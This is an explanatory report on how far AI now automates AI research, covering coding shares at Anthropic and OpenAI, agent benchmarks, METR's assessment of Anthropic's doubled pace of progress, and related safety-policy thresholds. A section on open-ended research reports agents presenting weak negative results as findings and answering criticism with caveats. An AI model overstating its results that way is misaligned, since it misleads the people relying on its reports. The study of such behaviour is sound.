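| Category | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| Decide | Choose this problem over others and give it computing power |
| Design | Suspect that the training data has too few long contracts, and plan to train two small models, one with more of them |
| Build | Write the code and assemble the extra contracts |
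| Run | Train both models, notice when something goes wrong, and fix it |
| Analyze | Work out whether the better score is a real improvement or luck |
| Communicate | Report the result to colleagues |

The laboratory then has to decide again, this time whether to use the extra contracts in its main model, try something else or drop the project.

Epoch AI rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). Brainstorming next quarter's projects rates a 1 if AI is only occasionally useful for it. A task rates a 3 if AI does large parts of the work but a person still makes the decisions and puts the parts together. If an engineer asks an agent to stop a certain kind of crash and the agent returns a working fix for approval, the task rates a 4.

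Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective. It tried to break down the tasks that need "taste" especially finely, because people disagree about how soon AI could do them. A list based on human work could also be misleading, because AI systems might not need to write each other memos, for example, and might make progress in ways that don't resemble today's research.

### Writing and fixing code

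The most detailed account from inside a company is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In May, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit share before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines it can trace to Claude, which may understate Claude's share because the tracing has gaps and ordinary software generated some of the other lines. But the share of lines doesn't measure Claude's share of the work, since engineers still direct and review what it writes. They also merge about eight times as much code per person as in 2024, so the remaining fifth could be as much code as they used to write in total.

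Anthropic also measured how often Claude Code succeeds at its staff's requests. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76 percent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates the work would normally take two to three days.

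A Claude model classified a session as successful if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. It could therefore miss mistakes that the user hadn't noticed. The mix of requests also changes over time, so some of the rise could come from people learning what to ask for.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains a similar analysis. Success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Many of those tasks might not count as successes by Anthropic's definition, so the two companies' rates are not comparable.

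Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own, though some disagree. Claude also reviews every proposed change before it goes in. When Anthropic tested these reviews on old code, they caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures. Human review has still become a bottleneck, because people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

### OpenAI's automated intern

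The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted in October 2025 that AI would be able to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated intern, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

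Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI reached the goal by its own metrics. The definition also allows an agent to qualify even if a researcher chose the task, specified it, and corrected the agent along the way.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, regardless of what the agent achieves. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands over to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

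OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to sort the text its agents produced. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for helping researchers with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the text. That share may understate the agents' part in planning, since a decision to drop a project takes far less text than a program. But OpenAI also says that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

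Some claims about AI's contribution are hard to check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 Sol as having saved researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model, Luna. The 81-page technical document OpenAI published with the models doesn't mention this.

### Experiments with a fixed goal

Agents perform best when someone else has chosen the goal and a program can measure progress. METR's RE-Bench, an early benchmark of this kind, tested agents and human experts on the same seven engineering problems under time limits. Another early benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later.

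Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that the result doesn't mean real training could become 52 times faster. Comparisons between models, and with a person, are more informative because all start from the same code. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* notes that the exercise runs on ordinary processors, not on the specialized chips that train large models.

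Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a harder test in August 2026. It used the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy. In the version Prime Intellect used, the aim is to do this in as few training steps as possible. Eighteen models worked alone for up to eight days, without internet access, from a starting point of 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which closed 82 percent of the gap between the starting point and the human record of 2,600.

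None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, and the best ones stood out in how they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one disappointing run or a crash caused by their own bug. Stronger ones repeated borderline experiments, went back to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed, and removed earlier improvements that no longer helped. This takes skill in reading results and deciding what to try next, so AI already has some research judgement, at least where experiments are quick and produce a numerical result.

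In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task closer to a laboratory's real work. Post-training teaches a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to follow instructions and reason. Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents had to post-train a small Qwen base model, using public data and no advice from people. In 104 hours, for about $12,000, they raised its score on six tests from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for Qwen's own post-trained version. Their model also matched Qwen's on a second set of tests that the agents didn't know about, scoring 48.2 against 47.9.

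The agents did this by combining known methods. All four started from the same public dataset within an hour and tried few alternatives afterwards. They noticed when examples were badly formatted or too easy but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. They also benefited from other people's work, because stronger AI models had generated much of the public data.

An Anthropic project from April 2026 left more of the research to the agents. It tested whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A method scored 0 percent if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent if it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. Claude agents, which designed all their own experiments, reached 97 percent. They worked for a combined 800 hours, probably several times as long as the two researchers,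 and used about $18,000 of computing. Their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen both the problem and how to score it.

### When no score defines success

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that has no score to improve. They used the main questions of two papers that were not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that analyzes tables is given data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and additional computing power for experiments. One author per paper graded the result as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

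Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault themselves, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. The agents' first ideas were also similar to the human authors'. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up the ambitious ones within ten hours, and then presented weak negative results as findings.

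The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. They asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later named. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, have long argued that AI will change society more slowly than its developers expect. But bias can't explain every problem, since both papers also broke the conference's page limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

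### What the next-step comparison measures

Anthropic concludes that "large performance gaps persist" in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. It also has some evidence that Claude is getting better at smaller decisions. It searched records of its researchers' work with Claude for moments when the researcher took a detour, such as pursuing the wrong explanation for a crash. It found 129, showed various Claude models the work up to each one, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

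The 64 percent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If one decision in ten were a detour and the rest were strong, the AI's suggestion would be better in about

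0.1 × 64 + 0.9 × 20 = 24 percent

of cases. Nobody knows the real proportion, and many decisions are neither detours nor especially strong.

The judge's hindsight also distorts both results. The judge knew what had happened after the researcher's choice but had to imagine what would have happened after the AI's, which makes the AI's choice look better when the researcher's failed and worse when it succeeded. The test is more useful for comparing models, since they all faced the same moments. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is therefore some evidence of improvement, though the models were only choosing the next step in an investigation that a person had started.

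### Better ways to measure research taste

Researchers call the ability to pick promising problems and methods "research taste". A fair test would have AI and experienced researchers choose both a problem and a method from the same information, before anyone knew the outcome. Someone would then carry out both choices and compare the results. The test would have to include choosing the problem because a good method for an unimportant problem is of little use.

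*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests one part of research taste. A model sees two research ideas and predicts which will score higher on a set of benchmarks. Running both ideas shows whether the prediction was right. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used the same kind of test and found that small models could outperform the leading ones after training on such comparisons. Developers can therefore teach models at least this part of research taste, but in these tests someone else has already chosen the goal and proposed both ideas.

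In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) also tested how AI agents choose research problems. They gave the agents the research literature in four areas up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers researchers published in 2026. The proposals resembled the 2026 papers about 26 percent as closely as those papers resembled one another in the earlier work they cited, and 18 percent as closely in their ideas. The agents often chose the same problems as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches.

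Resemblance to other researchers' work is an imperfect measure of taste, since the best idea of the year might resemble nothing else. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to rate the AI's proposals and real papers without telling them which were which. The AI's proposals scored lowest on expected chance of success. Those that matched no human paper got the lowest ratings, so they were probably not overlooked opportunities.

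However, the matching score may be a poor measure of ability, since models trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than newer models. The test also included small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the results are weak evidence about the best models.

### Will research taste stay human?

So far, automation has followed the order that researchers expected two years ago. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed AI researchers, who thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They predicted that coding would be automated first, initially by better assistants and then by agents that work alone. Most also expected AI R&D to speed up significantly once AI could solve the engineering tests of the time. METR's estimate that AI may have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic fits that prediction.

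Taste may not remain a human skill. Anthropic suggests that it might be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. The comparison is imperfect, because anyone can judge an explanation of a joke in seconds, while a research direction may take months to evaluate. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. That would make taste slow to improve, but models could still acquire it.

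A reliable AI reviewer could speed up this and other open-ended work. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the human experts agreed with it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

How much taste matters also depends on how much progress comes from good ideas. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. METR (2026) tested a similar idea on the original nanoGPT speedrun, where the aim is to cut training time. One of its researchers used Claude Code to help classify 77 record-breaking changes, which together made training 31 times faster. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as switching to a newer software library, made training about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas multiplied that speed-up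 by only about 1.5.

The deeper ideas may still matter more outside the contest. One of them, a training method called Muon, was original research that developers of large models such as Kimi K2 later adopted. AI agents shared credit for four of the 77 records, all with shallow or moderate ideas, but METR points out that many recent human records were no deeper.

The list of records also leaves out everything that failed. According to The Decoder, two of the most active human contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. Better taste would have saved them much of that time, but an agent can partly make up for poor taste by trying more ideas. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents completed about 10,000 runs in two weeks and beat the human record at the time. This works when an experiment takes minutes.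 A laboratory can't train its largest model 10,000 times, so someone has to decide which few ideas to test at that scale.

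## How much faster is AI research because of AI?

Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and AI is probably the main reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Both conclusions are uncertain, and outsiders can't see much of the evidence. The estimated speedup is also much smaller than other figures from Anthropic, whose staff merge eight times as much code as they used to and say AI makes them about twelve times faster.

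The figures differ because they measure three things. Code output is how much code people add to the company's codebase. Researcher uplift is how many times faster a researcher would have to do all their work, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues, to match the help that AI gives. The pace of progress is how fast the models get better, which also depends on computing power. A researcher could write eight times as much code and get three times as much research done, while the company's models improved only one and a half times as fast.

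### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Anthropic's contributors merged 2.5 times as much code per person per day in the last quarter of 2025 as in 2021 to 2024, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times as much in the second. In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa used the eightfold increase to estimate how much AI raises researchers' productivity.

Kwa starts with a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, in which research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does:

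research = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

If AI multiplies code output by *M* and the amount of other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of *M*^β, where β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people found reasonable when asked. For *M* = 8, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

The formula for a partial speed-up gives only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8), or 1.78, because it assumes a fixed mix of tasks. The Cobb-Douglas model lets extra code replace some of the other work. For example, a researcher who can test ten versions of an idea in a day needs to think less about which one to test.

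The eightfold rise in code suggests that much of the extra code is useful, as long as researchers spend their time sensibly. If code could not replace other work at all, they would need at most twice as much of it, because even if coding took no time, they could only double their other work, by spending the whole week on it instead of half.

Nobody knows how easily code replaces other work in AI research, so Kwa tried a range of possibilities. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 when two kinds of work are needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and 1 in the Cobb-Douglas model. Higher values mean that one can more easily stand in for the other. If AI makes an hour of coding *g* times as productive, and researchers divide their time in the best way, their uplift *U* and code output *M* are

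*U* = (β*g*^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ − 1))

*M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ − 1)

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, each value of σ leaves only one possible coding speed-up and one possible uplift.

| Elasticity σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
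| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely depends on how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so total code output can rise eightfold only if AI makes coding extremely fast. That leaves a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour produces the same amount of code, but it applies to almost everything they do.

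The two effects cancel almost exactly only because the increase happens to be close to 7.4 (*e*², where *e* is the base of natural logarithms). If code output had risen twentyfold, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.4 when σ is 0.5 and 6.0 when σ is 2.

Kwa considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible because they would mean that Anthropic's staff code more than 23 times faster while spending less than 17 percent of their time coding. Data on how staff now divide their time would narrow the range further.

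### Is the extra code worth as much?

Kwa's model treats every line of code as equally valuable, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers, those who worked both with and without AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when AI was allowed, with a central estimate of 1.83. If the same is true at Anthropic, its staff produce only about 4.4 times as much code after adjusting for the extra lines, and the uplift falls to about 2.1.

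Kwa doubts that wordier AI code could explain more than about a factor of two. AI already wrote most of the company's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the older ones, so most of the later rise from 2.5 to 8 times must have another cause.

AI probably also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which people have to design and review carefully. Kwa modeled this by assuming, for example, that if AI makes unimportant code 27 times faster to write, it makes important code only 3 times faster. The estimated uplift then falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much of their coding time researchers used to spend on unimportant code.

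Some of the new code may be close to worthless. At METR, people have used AI to build a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. METR's survey of technical workers found the same gap between speed and value. People may also write more code than is useful because coding with AI is fun.

According to the note, others at METR disagree with its assumptions and conclusion. One of them, Nate Rush, thinks a twofold uplift is plausible but that no single measure can establish it this early. Rush suggests that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code might be closer to 2.5-fold than 8-fold. In the Cobb-Douglas model, a 2.5-fold increase gives an uplift of only 1.6-fold.

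The eightfold figure is also an average across everyone who contributes code, not a measure of a typical researcher's experience. Engineers who build products may account for part of the increase, and their work can bring in customers without improving the next model.

The calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times faster too, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa judges overall that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. That seems a fair reading of the code data, but Rush's objection shows that fairly ordinary assumptions can push the figure below 2.

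### Why faster researchers don't speed up research as much

Faster researchers may still have to wait for the computing power to run their experiments. Kwa allows for this with a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research:

overall speed-up = researcher uplift^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5, which Kwa thinks would basically require AI to do more than 90 percent of coding. The exponents are a judgement about how much labor and computing power each contribute, so these results are approximate.

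Computing power has been tripling every year, which by this formula would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year even without help from AI. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast, but AI's help alone would only double the speed.

This is why Kwa's estimate can be compatible with what Anthropic said in April 2026, when it released information on Claude Mythos Preview. The company said AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress, and that AI helped mainly with engineering and much less with research judgement. Researchers could already have been more than twice as fast by then.

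### What METR found inside Anthropic

Public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so outsiders need evidence from inside the companies, as Anthropic itself argues. METR's assessment is the most thorough attempt so far to gather it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, staffing, AI use and the computing power used to train models. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work.

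The staff could see scores for models that Anthropic had not released and the dates when most of its employees got access to them. A company's most capable models can help with its research long before customers can use them, so release dates alone would give a misleading picture of progress. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

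Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 on tasks with clear goals and checkable results. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR doesn't know how far the conclusion applies to other work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's speedup. Bot Mutiny reports that METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025.

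In an interview, one researcher gave METR an example of how AI helps: people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now they tried far more ideas. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI, Brinsa writes. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

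### How the capabilities index works

The main public evidence for the doubling is AECI, Anthropic's index of model capabilities. It is a version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's version probably draws on a larger set of internal benchmarks, according to the writer Benjamin Todd.

The index estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, choosing the values that best fit all the results. A model that gets half the questions right on a hard test can therefore rank above one that gets 90 percent right on an easy test, even if the two models have no test in common. An average of benchmark scores would not work, because developers stop using old tests once every model passes them, and new tests are harder.

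METR estimated that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

METR also tried other ways of constructing the index and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The range is wide partly because the index has no natural unit. Going from 150 to 160 may take more or less improvement than going from 140 to 150. If the analyst assumes difficult tasks are spread further apart, the same recent results count as more progress. Brinsa reports that METR found most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

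The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations. The index may have understated how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the company's later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Many of the benchmarks are also nearly saturated, so they no longer distinguish well between the best models.

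METR based its figure of about two on both the index and evidence it could not publish, so someone who has only the index could reasonably arrive at a lower number.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic might simply have caught up in late 2025 with a method that OpenAI had adopted earlier. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount about a year later. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, since agents were not good enough then. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this account. It found acceleration on three of four measures of capability and linked it to reasoning models.

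METR agrees that causes other than AI's help probably mattered in late 2025. It is harder to explain why progress has stayed fast since then. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's pace also stayed at its new level after its own speed-up, so a lasting speed-up isn't by itself evidence that AI caused it. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI.

A single unusually large advance could also make the whole trend look steeper. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier models, and *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company, which had interviewed the people responsible, as attributing the gains it could identify to human research. If one such advance fully explained the steeper trend, scores would have jumped once and then risen at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,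 accepts that the public models' scores can be read this way but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out.

A jump combined with a smaller change in the trend still fits the data. When dprkay redrew METR's chart, a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate matched quite well. That would leave a smaller acceleration to attribute to AI, though still a substantial one.

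Extra computing power for experiments may also account for some of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that doesn't include the computing power a company uses to test its researchers' ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments. Counting the growth in this computing power separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent.

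The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives because outsiders don't know how much computing power its experiments use. It also depends on what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, one could reasonably credit AI with some of the resulting progress. But the distinction matters in practice because, if much of the progress comes from extra computing power, limiting that power would slow research more than you would expect from METR's 80 percent figure.

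### What the redactions leave out

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers.

Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can't see how much AI helps at each stage of training, so they can't tell whether it has sped up the hardest parts or mainly the easier ones. They also can't check METR's claim that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

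METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable. Anthropic ended this check before METR had reached a conclusion.

METR disclosed reasons to be cautious about its judgement. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

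Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to Brinsa. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. The company's reason for them is plausible, since competitors could benefit from a method for speeding up research. But the redactions would also hide weak evidence, and readers have only METR's word that the evidence is strong.

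### Does a doubled pace mean researchers are ten times faster?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

Models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find methods that use it better. AI speeds up only the search for methods. Suppose each source used to provide one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while computing power still provides one, methods have to provide three, which means improving three times as fast. If methods had provided two-thirds of the old progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the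 range to 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how large the speed-up is and how much of it is due to AI.

Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so if computing power for experiments stays fixed, progress on methods rises with the square root of researchers' effective speed. Researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast for progress to be 2 to 3 times as fast.

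The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the uplift may have to be about 10, though it could be substantially more or less. It would be as if each researcher got ten days of work done every day. That would help more than hiring ten times as many people, who would have to coordinate and would often duplicate work.

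The result depends heavily on how much the pace has increased. The table shows the results of Cotra's steps for other figures that METR considered possible, before any upward adjustment for ideas getting harder to find. These results assume that AI caused the whole increase and that methods previously provided between half and two-thirds of progress.

| Overall pace of progress | Required speed-up in finding methods | Required researcher uplift |
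|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

When METR includes all developers' models, the pace is 1.4 times the old one. If that is the true pace, Kwa's estimate of 2.83 would be about right, but a doubled pace would require a much higher number.

The two estimates rest on different assumptions. Kwa estimates how much faster AI makes research, and an uplift of 3.5 is enough to double its speed. Cotra estimates how much faster the models improve, and part of that improvement comes from training compute whether or not research speeds up. By Cotra's steps, an uplift of 2.83 would make researchers find better methods about 1.7 times as fast, but the models would improve only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Cotra also gives labor slightly less weight, with an exponent of 0.5 instead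 of 0.55, and adds the allowance for harder ideas. Kwa's calculation leaves this out because it starts from code that researchers have already written, so the allowance isn't needed.

Kwa's estimate is also based on code from April to June and counts only help with coding, while METR's data run to the end of October and include any help from AI. Researchers could well have become faster in between, as new models arrived and helped with more than coding. But a rise from 2.8 to 10 in about four months would be very large, so at least one of the estimates is probably quite inaccurate.

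More computing power for experiments would bring these estimates closer together. In Cotra's model, doubling computing power beyond its normal growth halves the uplift that researchers need. A range of 6.3 to 9 would fall to about 3.1 to 4.5, not far above Kwa's figure. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic expanded its experiments along with its researchers' speed, the tenfold estimate is probably too high.

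Cotra notes that the tenfold figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, staff answered with emoji reactions, and on average they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

Self-reported productivity gains have risen quickly. wunan, who suspected that the numbers were inflated, reported in *wunan's Shortform* that an earlier Anthropic system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model) gave a median of 2 times and a mean above 3 among heavy users. In March 2026, the median was 4 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responded by asking how the survey was worded and how long people had spent answering it, and urged Anthropic to give its own estimate of how much faster its researchers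 were. Since the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed, the similarity between Cotra's 10 and the poll's 12 adds little support to either.

### How Anthropic's own account has changed

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report judged the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research to be very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but found that the report didn't adequately support it. The report relied mainly on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report's argument focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before then.

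In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not think the speed had doubled yet, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident than before because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

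METR could read a private version of the August report, which was less reassuring than the public one. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

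The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of two. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, the company reaches a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work. Cotra explains that the acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more computing power or other resources.

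In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's statements moved closer to that view over the autumn. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and a later card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7, according to Mowshowitz. Some outside experts had expected much less; Greenblatt, for example, had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

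At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

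The policy treats an expected doubling the same as an observed one, so Anthropic's announcement doesn't confirm METR's estimate that the pace has already doubled. The two also use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained period before AI helped much. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow during METR's baseline period, which METR considers possible, a doubling by METR's measure could fall short of the doubling the policy describes.

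## Could automated AI research keep speeding itself up?

It could, if each improvement in AI adds more to research than the next one requires. Data on past progress suggest that this may be so, but they are sparse, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could still stop the process. Informed people disagree by more than a decade about when AI will be able to do everything that people can.

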